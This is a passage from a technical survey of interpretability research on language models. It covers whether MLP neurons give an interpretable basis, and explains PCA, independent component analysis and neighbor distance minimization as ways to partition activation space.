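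Some neurons still looked meaningful. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds by correlating every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of the neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs, and these usually had clear interpretations. In McCann's tests, the raw coordinates of the residual stream showed little such agreement across seeds. Even so, 1% to 5% of the neurons is far too few for a complete division.

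### Circuits made of neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who compared learned features with "neurons" often used the MLP's output instead of the actual neuron activations, which come one step earlier, before the network maps them back to the residual stream. That output lies in a space without preferred axes.

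They compared the options on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the model's units by their influence on this preference, and tested the ranking on 40 other pairs. A circuit consists of the top *k* units. To test it, they replaced every other unit's activation with its average and measured *m*, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one:

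faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also computed the same ratio with the circuit replaced and everything else intact, which should be 0 if no important unit is missing.

Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features when the researchers ranked units with integrated gradients, a standard method that averages a unit's gradient over several intermediate inputs. Ranking units with RelP closed this gap. RelP multiplies a unit's change in activation by a single gradient, computed while holding the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values. With RelP,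 about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. In most of a set of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Because they picked the 23 neurons by hand, we learn less from the case study about the other 234. They also acknowledge that full circuits are still too large for a person to read easily.

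All these tests start from a task that people chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons in six layers makes Llama-3.1-8B choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". They measured how far an intervention moved the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

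| Neurons removed, in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons of the group | 4.99 |
| All neurons except four that are almost always important | 3.15 |
| All neurons except the group and those four | 0.053 |

The ten remaining neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, account for nearly all of what these layers contribute after "an". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect.

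With such groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on only 3.3%. The other prompts may involve computations spread over more neurons, or groups that the search missed. The "an" group also shows that interpretable neurons need not be independent. Its neurons redundantly support the same prediction, so removing one does almost no damage, while removing several disrupts the prediction. A researcher who patched these neurons one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

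### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 publicly available transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate. They called a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

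Neuron features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer from different seeds. Transcoders with 32,000 features shared about 9,800 of them, including about 7,600 neuron features. Transcoders with a million features shared only about 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, and slightly under half of the shared features were neuron features.

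This is good evidence that the neuron axes matter to the MLP's computation, but weaker evidence that they match concepts. A transcoder is trained to imitate a function made up of neurons, so training can lead it to copy them even if their activations are hard to interpret. In the same study, 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases had a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to them, but almost none had such a neuron. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, 20.1% of the phrases had such a neuron. A learned dictionary can therefore separate narrow properties of a text that no single neuron isolates. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how many of these extra features the model uses.

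### Describing what a neuron does

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most ambitious case for neurons. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's MLPs consist of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This would be surprising in arbitrary coordinates, because a random rotation makes a vector's entries roughly normally distributed, and the largest 7.8% of normally distributed values account for only about 38% of the squared length.

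To find out what a neuron does when it is strongly active, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used it. They then clustered these small circuits into modes, each representing one way the network uses the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. For instance, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. One could cluster the strong activations of any direction in the neuron space this way, so anyone arguing for the neuron axes has to show that they do better than random directions. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in this part of their work, but the 2.9% figure and their scores for neuron descriptions cover only neurons.

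Researchers usually check a description with a detection test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a typical procedure:

1. A language model reads the texts on which a neuron was most active and writes a description.
2. It receives 20 new texts, 10 on which the neuron was active and 10 on which it was silent.
3. Using only the description, it decides which are which.

Neurons in a transformer designed to have few active neurons scored 0.866, where guessing would score 0.5. That is about 43% higher than the score for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss, which implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary transformer. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy in telling texts that activate a neuron from random text. The 95% isn't comparable with the 0.866, because the difficulty depends on the texts. For example, a passage about Colorado is much harder to tell from one about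 Utah than from a random passage.

A simulation test is stricter. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token, and the researchers put these predictions into the network in place of the real values. If the description is good, this should repair the damage that removing the neuron causes. Tigges and colleagues found that simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though they tested only strong activations. They also used the descriptions to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that merely fitted the examples they came from would be unlikely to do this.

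Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a model could sort texts by the unit that activated on them. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Tigges and colleagues argue that the weaker activations matter little because most of a neuron's influence on the model comes from the top and bottom 3% of its values. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite view, that neurons with several meanings are widespread. But its method also splits a neuron's activations into a few groups and describes each one, so the disagreement is partly about whether a neuron with several describable groups counts as interpretable.

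### What counts as one concept

By a generous standard, Cammarata estimates from early checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have a single main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% serve two related purposes, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring cases during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its inputs unrelated.

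Knowing how a neuron developed can explain why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but one still can't tell from the neuron's value which of them is present. This ambiguity is a problem for a division whose parts should each carry one kind of information. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on how far one looks into the weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and advises against relying on one score.

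*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than on the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The paper uses the J-lens to read such contributions. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) explains that this technique averages Jacobians over many tokens. Jacobians are matrices that describe how small changes at one layer affect later processing. The result is a linear map that shows which concepts an intermediate vector represents.

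By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. The standard is less demanding than requiring each neuron to have a single meaning. The "John" neuron meets it because its two uses share a word, even though replacing its activation with the value from another text could change a statement about software or one about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were less concentrated, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

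In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their inputs and outputs. These neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Larger models need more neurons

The 2.9% result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how it changes with size in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured what share of the neurons must be kept, choosing the most active on each token, for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. This share fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons that had to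 be kept still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

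Part of the increase may come from the loss limit. Larger models have a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute error. The figures don't contradict the circuits of 200 neurons, because the two studies used different tests. Arora and colleagues had to preserve only the preference between two verb forms and set all other neurons to their average values, while this study had to preserve predictions on ordinary text and set the other neurons to zero. But the figures limit what the 2.9% result can support, because nobody could read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand one prediction, even if every description were good.

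inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons and not 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss limit.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, since each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead of the router. None of these measurements tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function, which would require people or models to label a large sample of neurons.

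### The choice of text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like Goodfire's depend on the prompts behind them. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behavior, so neuron descriptions have to work on unusual text as well. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, on gibberish, on tokens that make models malfunction, on system prompts and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

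The objection applies to much of the recent evidence. Shilov and colleagues drew almost all their prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. Shabalin and Piotrowski used mostly English text and only models without chat training. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A neuron that seems to respond only to Colorado in a billion words of ordinary prose could also respond to something else in computer code. The objection doesn't show that such neurons are common, but a low rate of polysemanticity on familiar text can't rule that out.

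### What this means for the residual stream

Even if individual neurons were interpretable, they would not give the residual stream interpretable coordinates, because neuron activations and the residual stream are different spaces. The hundredfold gap in circuit size between neuron activations and MLP outputs shows how much this difference matters. The neurons' output vectors do provide many candidate directions in the stream. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors keep roughly the same meaning across layers, so a researcher could use them to interpret the stream at many depths.

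However, as in GPT-2 Small, each layer has too many output vectors for them to form a partition. Many neurons also write along directions related to those they read. In the 12 models that *Understanding Gated Neurons* examined, the typical cosine between a neuron's read and write directions was positive in early layers, where neurons strengthen what they read, and negative in the last layers, where they weaken it.

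Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The argument is that the stream needs much more compression because it carries information between all the layers, and that if the neurons were in superposition too, the interference would add up to too much noise. If this is right, features could align cleanly with the neuron axes and still not be separable into perpendicular directions in the stream. This is an expectation, not a measurement, but it fits the finding that neurons can be interpretable while the stream's coordinates are not.

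Research on arithmetic shows how learned and fixed divisions can be combined. Feucht and colleagues first learned subspaces that affected Llama-3.1-8B's answers, then selected the neurons whose output vectors lay along them. They identified 28 neurons in one layer that carry out addition and write to a low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Shilov and colleagues used these results to check their own method.

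## What do variance and non-Gaussianity reveal without labels?

Interpretable neurons don't divide up the residual stream, so one way to divide it is to learn a rotation from the activations. Without labels, the rotation can depend only on the shape of the cloud of points that the activations form. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the cloud's variance, or how far it spreads in each direction. Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the distribution of values along each direction, and looks for directions where this distribution is as far as possible from Gaussian (bell-shaped).

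### Principal component analysis

PCA has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix *C*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average product of coordinates *i* and *j*.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *C*, which are perpendicular directions *e* with *Ce* = λ*e*, and sort them by λ, the variance along *e*.

The PCA eigenvectors form the rows of an orthogonal matrix *R*, so splitting the rotated coordinates into blocks partitions the activation space. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first *k* keep at least as much variance as any other *k*-dimensional subspace. PCA is therefore a natural baseline in patching tests of learned partitions.

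However, PCA can't separate *a* from *b* in the earlier two-variable example. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, so *C* is the identity matrix and every direction has the same variance. If the network stored *a* twice as strongly, the variance would be 4 along *a*'s direction and 1 along *b*'s, and PCA would find both directions.

PCA also fails if the variables' directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose the network writes *a* along (1, 0) and *b* along (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The activation is then

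*x* = (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*).

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first principal direction lies halfway between the two variables' directions, and the second is perpendicular to it. The coordinates along them are 0.89(*a* + *b*) and 0.45(*b* − *a*), so each mixes both variables equally.

### Whitening

Whitening removes the differences in variance by dividing each PCA coordinate by its standard deviation. In this example, it gives (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. These are the same, up to sign, as the coordinates in the earlier example, where the variables' directions were perpendicular.

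Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, consider data of the form *x* = *As*, where *A* is an unknown invertible matrix and *s* contains uncorrelated sources of variance 1. Whitening turns the data into *z* = *Ãs*, with a new matrix *Ã*. The covariance of *z* is the identity, and it also equals *ÃÃ*ᵀ, so *Ã* must be orthogonal. Only a rotation is left to find, but variance can't identify it because whitened data have a variance of 1 in every direction.

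### Finding the least Gaussian directions

ICA finds the remaining rotation by assuming that the sources are independent, not merely uncorrelated. In the standard example, two people are talking in a room, and two microphones each record a different mixture of their voices. ICA can recover the separate voices from the recordings alone. If ICA is applied to activations, the sources would be the strengths of features, and the columns of *A* would be the features' directions.

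The central limit theorem suggests that a sum of independent variables usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves do. A direction that mixes several independent sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source, so we can search for single sources by looking for the least Gaussian directions.

Excess kurtosis is a simple measure of this. Elhage and colleagues computed kurtosis across the coordinates of one activation, but ICA needs it for the values along one direction across many tokens. In the whitened example, a direction at an angle θ from *a* reads cos θ · *a* + sin θ · *b*, and its excess kurtosis is

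−2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

This is −2 when the direction captures only *a* or only *b*, and −1 halfway between them, so its absolute value is largest exactly when the direction isolates one variable.

A few extreme values can dominate kurtosis, so programs often use a function that grows more slowly, such as log cosh. These functions approximate negentropy, the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the variable's own entropy. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated components of variance 1, the total correlation equals a constant minus the sum of the components' negentropies. Making the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible is therefore the same as minimizing the total correlation between blocks of size 1.

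FastICA, the most common algorithm, works on whitened activations *z*:

1. Start with a random direction *w* of length 1.
2. Compute the average of *z* · *g*(*w*ᵀ*z*) and subtract *w* times the average of *g*′(*w*ᵀ*z*). Here *g* is the derivative of the chosen function, such as tanh for log cosh.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new *w*.
4. Repeat until the direction stops changing, apart from its sign.

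To find many components at once, the program updates all the directions together and makes them perpendicular again after each round.

In the example, with *g*(*u*) = *u*³, which corresponds to kurtosis, each round cubes the tangent of the angle between *w* and *a*. A search that starts 30 degrees from *a* is 10.9 degrees away after one round, 0.4 degrees after two, and almost exactly aligned with *a* after three. A search that starts at exactly 45 degrees never moves, which is one reason to start from a random direction.

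### When the components are unique

The main attraction of ICA is a theorem that Pierre Comon proved in 1994. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) states it for data *x* = *As*, where *A* is an invertible matrix and *s* contains the sources. If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the distribution of *x* determines *A* up to the order, scale and sign of its columns. These remain arbitrary because *x* doesn't change if we reorder the sources and their columns together, or multiply a source by a nonzero constant and divide its column by the same constant.

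Two Gaussian sources can't be separated this way because, after whitening, they form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this ambiguity can be confined to the Gaussian sources, so the others can still be identified.

Activations may not meet the theorem's conditions. An invertible *A* allows no more sources than dimensions, which rules out superposition, and the features of a text are rarely fully independent. Ribot and colleagues show that independence can generally be relaxed to pairwise mean independence, where knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of any other. If even one pair fails this condition, *A* is generally no longer unique.

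When the method uses fourth-order statistics, for example, pairwise mean independence gives a unique answer only if every source has a different kurtosis. In the two-variable example, *a* and *b* have the same kurtosis, and the original coordinates *h*₁ and *h*₂ are pairwise mean independent too, even though they share 1 bit of information. Pairwise mean independence therefore doesn't distinguish the original coordinates from the correct ones, *a* and *b*, but full independence does.

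### Directions that need not be perpendicular

ICA's rotation is orthogonal only in the whitened space. Undoing the whitening stretches the space, so the components' directions may no longer be perpendicular. In the example with directions 53 degrees apart, ICA recovers (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which cannot both be columns of an orthogonal matrix.

This flexibility means that reading a component and changing it require different directions. Here *a* = *x*₁ − 0.75*x*₂, so one reads *a* by multiplying the activation by (1, −0.75). To change *a* without changing *b*, however, one has to move the activation along (1, 0). In an orthogonal partition the two directions are the same, which is why the formula for subspace patching uses the same rows of *R* twice. To patch an ICA component, one instead adds

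(*s*_source − *s*_base)*d*

to the base activation, where *s* is the component's value and *d* is the matching column of *A*. ICA therefore learns a basis, but usually not a partition with an orthogonal *R*.

### Independent subspaces

Some variables need more than one direction. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, and all days are equally likely. The circle's two coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because their squares add up to a constant. The excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction of the plane, so kurtosis shows that the plane is non-Gaussian but can't pick out any direction within it.

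Independent subspace analysis (ISA) keeps such a plane together. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2020) defines its model as *x* = *As*, where *s* consists of mutually independent groups of sources, none of which contains a smaller independent part. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) studies such models through cumulant tensors, higher-order counterparts of the covariance matrix. An entry of the sources' cumulant tensor is zero if it combines sources from different groups.

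As with any partition, the axes inside each subspace remain arbitrary. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) proves a similar result for certain nonlinear mixtures, where groups of sources are identifiable up to the order of the groups and an invertible transformation within each group.

One way to find the groups is to run ordinary ICA and then put components that still depend on one another in the same group. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* gives sufficient conditions for this method to work. Huang and Hahn's NDM also looks for blocks that share little information, but requires the blocks to be perpendicular in the original space.

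### ICA on word embeddings

Researchers applied ICA to word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, before they applied it to the activations of large language models. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) found that a few readable axes described each word. "Ferrari", for example, had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

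They also fitted ICA separately to embeddings for seven languages, using 50,000 words for each, and used translations to compare the axes. Many axes had close counterparts across languages, such as those for ships and the sea, plants or meals. PCA's axes matched much less well. The fitting didn't use the translations, so the agreement is good evidence that ICA finds structure in the data, but it doesn't show that a language model computes with the same axes.

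### Making ICA work on language models

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected one million residual-stream activations at random positions in a varied collection of texts. Standard FastICA often failed on these data. It counts as converged only when every direction has stopped changing, so a few unstable components can cause a whole layer to fail. Liu and Han made three changes:

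- They divided each activation by its length before whitening, so that a few very long activations would not dominate.
- If the strict test failed, they accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, and marked the others as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged before they reduced the number of components.

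| Activations | Strict test only | With the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

The 95% rule counts more layers as converged partly because it is more lenient, but dividing activations by their length also helps under the strict test. This division discards information, though probably not much that the next layer would use, since that layer normalizes the activation first. When ICA converges on a layer only with fewer components, it describes only part of that layer's activation space.

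Fitting ICA takes much less computation than training an SAE for every layer. Liu and Han point out that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. But their program has to hold all the activations in memory, and *Future projects*, a page on the project's website, describes this as a limit for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

### What the components respond to

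Projections of these activations onto random directions were close to Gaussian. Projections onto the directions of public SAE features had clearly higher excess kurtosis, and those onto ICA's directions had the highest. ICA maximizes non-Gaussianity, so its high kurtosis is unsurprising. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't directly reward kurtosis. The comparison may slightly favor ICA, because it uses the directions for reading ICA components but the directions for writing SAE features.

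Directions with high kurtosis tend to respond to narrow patterns. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs to respond as it does to the full text, testing up to 11. Components with higher kurtosis usually needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A direction that is active only on the word "after" has a very heavy-tailed distribution, while one that responds to a broad topic is active more often and looks more Gaussian. Ranking directions by kurtosis therefore favors those that are easiest to describe, which aren't necessarily the most important ones.

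To test how interpretable the components are, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Expert annotators read the texts on which each component was most active, wrote a short label, and revised it after trying new sentences. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The most common kinds of component responded to single words (54) or short phrases (33), but some responded to the topic or structure of a whole sentence.

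One GPT-2 component, for example, responded to video-game language. Its value was 21.5 on a sentence about waiting to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about waiting to leave before dinner. A second expert wrote such matched pairs for all 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported.

Kurtosis partly predicted which components the annotators could label. Every component they labelled with high confidence had an excess kurtosis of at least 1.2, whereas six of the eight unlabelled ones had 1.2 or less. But one Qwen component had an excess kurtosis of 184, and the annotators' best label for it, a memorized string in a code snippet, was low-confidence.

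The audit shows that people can form testable descriptions of most ICA components, but not that these components are easier to describe than PCA directions, random directions or SAE features, because the annotators didn't label those in the same way. The second expert also saw the original labels, so a blind test might have produced more disagreement.

### Comparison with PCA and sparse autoencoders

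Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures how much information a few components contain about a concept. To test for world news, for instance, it ranks the components by how much their average values differ between world-news articles and others. It then trains a linear classifier on the top *k* components and tests it on new articles.

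Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA did about as well as the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. If ICA keeps every dimension, its components are a rotation of PCA's whitened coordinates, so both sets contain the same information. ICA's advantage over PCA must therefore come mostly from the choice of axes. This suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better criterion than variance for isolating these concepts.

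The other test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the *N* components most associated with a class to zero. Ideally, this lowers the score of a classifier for that class without affecting classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the public SAEs at small and moderate *N*, but lost its advantage at large *N*. On the project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, Liu and Han explain that removing 500 components takes away a large share of a small basis, so it also disturbs other classes. SAEs have many more features to choose from. They caution that the benchmark is sensitive to its settings. It also didn't include PCA, so it can't show whether ICA's advantage comes from non-Gaussianity or from having few components.

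They also found the SAE feature closest in direction to each ICA component. Most components had a moderate match. A GPT-2 component for conditional repetition had a cosine of 0.75 with its nearest feature, and one for "after" had 0.44. A component for "water" had only 0.10, and its nearest feature was inactive on the text where the component was strongest. A cosine of 0.10 is no match, because even a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of about 30,000 features in 768 dimensions.

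SAE features and ICA components can also respond differently to the same text. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE features mostly peaked on single words, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". So ICA recovers some of the same structure as SAEs, but each method also finds directions that the other does not.

### Dependence, stability and use by the model

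Independent component analysis (ICA) returns components whether or not independent ones exist. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the assumptions fail, the algorithm finds the most non-Gaussian projections. Kurtosis is measured along one direction at a time, so high values don't show that the components are independent of one another.

*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measured dependence between components of word embeddings. If two components with mean 0 and variance 1 are independent, the average product of their squares is 1. This average was 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, and 2.32 for one about DNA and one about acids. Words such as "ribose" had large values on both the DNA and acids components. For the dishes component and one about scholars and statesmen, the average was 0.99,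 though a value near 1 doesn't prove independence.

The remaining dependence between components partly reflected their meanings. Oyama and colleagues asked a language model which of two components was more closely related to a third. It chose the one with the strongest higher-order correlation with the third 69% of the time, and one with a low correlation 27% of the time. Related topics tend to occur together, and if the underlying sources are dependent, no rotation of whitened data can make the components fully independent.

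Comon's theorem also doesn't guarantee that ICA will find the same components in every run, because real data are limited and may not fit the model. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida et al., 2026) applied ICA to the activations that three vision-language models compute for parts of images, and found components for objects such as zebras and positions such as the upper left corner. When the researchers reran ICA on one model's activations from different random starting points, the share of object and position components at each layer stayed similar, but individual components could change. A label for a single component is therefore less reliable than a finding about a whole layer.

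A component can be readable without playing any part in the model's computation. Liu and Han's perturbation test doesn't rule this out, because it measures the effect on separately trained classifiers and not on the model's own predictions. Kitano and colleagues point out that linking their components to what the models can do would require interventions or tests on tasks.

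## How does neighbor distance minimization learn a partition?

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which Huang and Hahn presented at ICLR 2026, learns to split activation space into perpendicular subspaces of several dimensions each. ICA, by contrast, finds single directions, which usually aren't perpendicular in the original activation space. NDM rotates the space so that, within each block of the rotated coordinates, activations lie as close as possible to their nearest neighbors. Whether short distances separate different kinds of information depends on how the network arranges its features.

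### Groups of mutually exclusive features

Huang and Hahn argue that superposition may depend more fundamentally on features being mutually exclusive than on each feature being rarely active, which is the usual explanation. If two features with overlapping directions are each active in only 1% of texts, but always in the same ones, they still interfere whenever they are active.

Neighbor distance minimization assumes that features come in groups, that at most one feature in a group is active at a time, and that different groups are independent of one another. The network can then give each group its own perpendicular subspace. The abstract of *Transformers learn factored representations* states a related condition, that perpendicular subspaces lose no information if the factors they represent are conditionally independent, but lose some otherwise.

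Huang and Hahn used the same kind of tiny network as Elhage and colleagues to test whether training produces this arrangement. The network compresses a vector *x* of 40 feature strengths into *h* = *Wx*, which has 12 numbers, then approximates *x* as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. The features formed two groups of 20. In every example, each group had a 25% chance of having no active features. Otherwise, one random feature in the group was active, with a strength between 0 and 1.

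After training, the directions of features in different groups were perpendicular, while those within a group overlapped. Each group occupied five dimensions, and the network explained all but 5.9% of the variance in *x*.

This arrangement weakened when the groups were rarely active together. Raising each group's chance of being inactive from 25% to 75% cut the share of examples with both groups active from 56% to 6%, and directions from different groups began to overlap slightly. Features in different groups are then almost mutually exclusive too, so interference between them does little harm.

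The amount of room also matters. Huang and Hahn trained networks with four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features:

| Dimensions | Unexplained variance | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6% | The two large groups overlap |
| 12 | 6.6% | The groups are perpendicular |
| 16 | 1.6% | Some features within a group are perpendicular too |

With 10 dimensions, the network sacrificed the large groups, whose features are each active in 5% of examples, compared with 15% for features in the small groups. This makes the hypothesis less plausible for rare subjects in a language model. For example, a group of features for chess openings would be inactive in nearly all text, so reserving perpendicular dimensions for it would do little to reduce the model's training loss.

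### Other reasons for features to share a subspace

Perpendicular subspaces can also form without such groups, as Elhage and colleagues had seen in networks whose features were all independent. *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) explains this as a trade-off between the number of overlaps and their size. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda gives the example of fitting 1,000 directions into 100 dimensions. If 500 of them go into the first 50 dimensions and 500 into the rest, 250,000 pairs are exactly perpendicular, but the directions within each half are more crowded. Spreading all 1,000 over the whole space makes the worst overlaps smaller, but nearly every pair overlaps a little.

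A single large space is better if large overlaps increase the network's loss disproportionately, but otherwise many small subspaces can be better. Finding perpendicular subspaces in a network therefore doesn't show that the features inside each one exclude one another. Nanda also doubts that a partition is always the best way to make many pairs perpendicular.

Huang and Hahn expect features that often occur together to be perpendicular. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct challenge, using a similar small network trained on real text. Its features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding words such as prepositions, and each input recorded which of these 10,000 words occurred in a passage. Words that tended to occur together often had overlapping directions. This interference was useful because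 the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

This solution also needs smaller weights. If each of 10,000 features gets a direction of length about 1, the squared weights add up to about 10,000, whereas projecting the data onto its 1,000 main directions of variation requires only 1,000. Consistent with this, Prieto and colleagues found more clustering of related words in networks with few dimensions, or with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

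The groups in Huang and Hahn's artificial data were independent, but real text has many correlations between groups. Features may share dimensions because they rarely occur together or because they are related, a distinction that *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also makes. An NDM block could therefore contain related concepts that are often active at once, rather than the alternative values of a single variable.

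### The loss

Let *R*ₛ be the rows of *R* that belong to block *s*. For each activation *h*ₙ, NDM finds the distance to its nearest neighbor within that block:

εₛ(*n*) = the smallest value of ‖*R*ₛ*h*ₙ − *R*ₛ*h*ₘ‖ over all *m* other than *n*.

It then looks for the orthogonal matrix *R* that minimizes the average of εₛ(*n*) over all activations, summed over the blocks.

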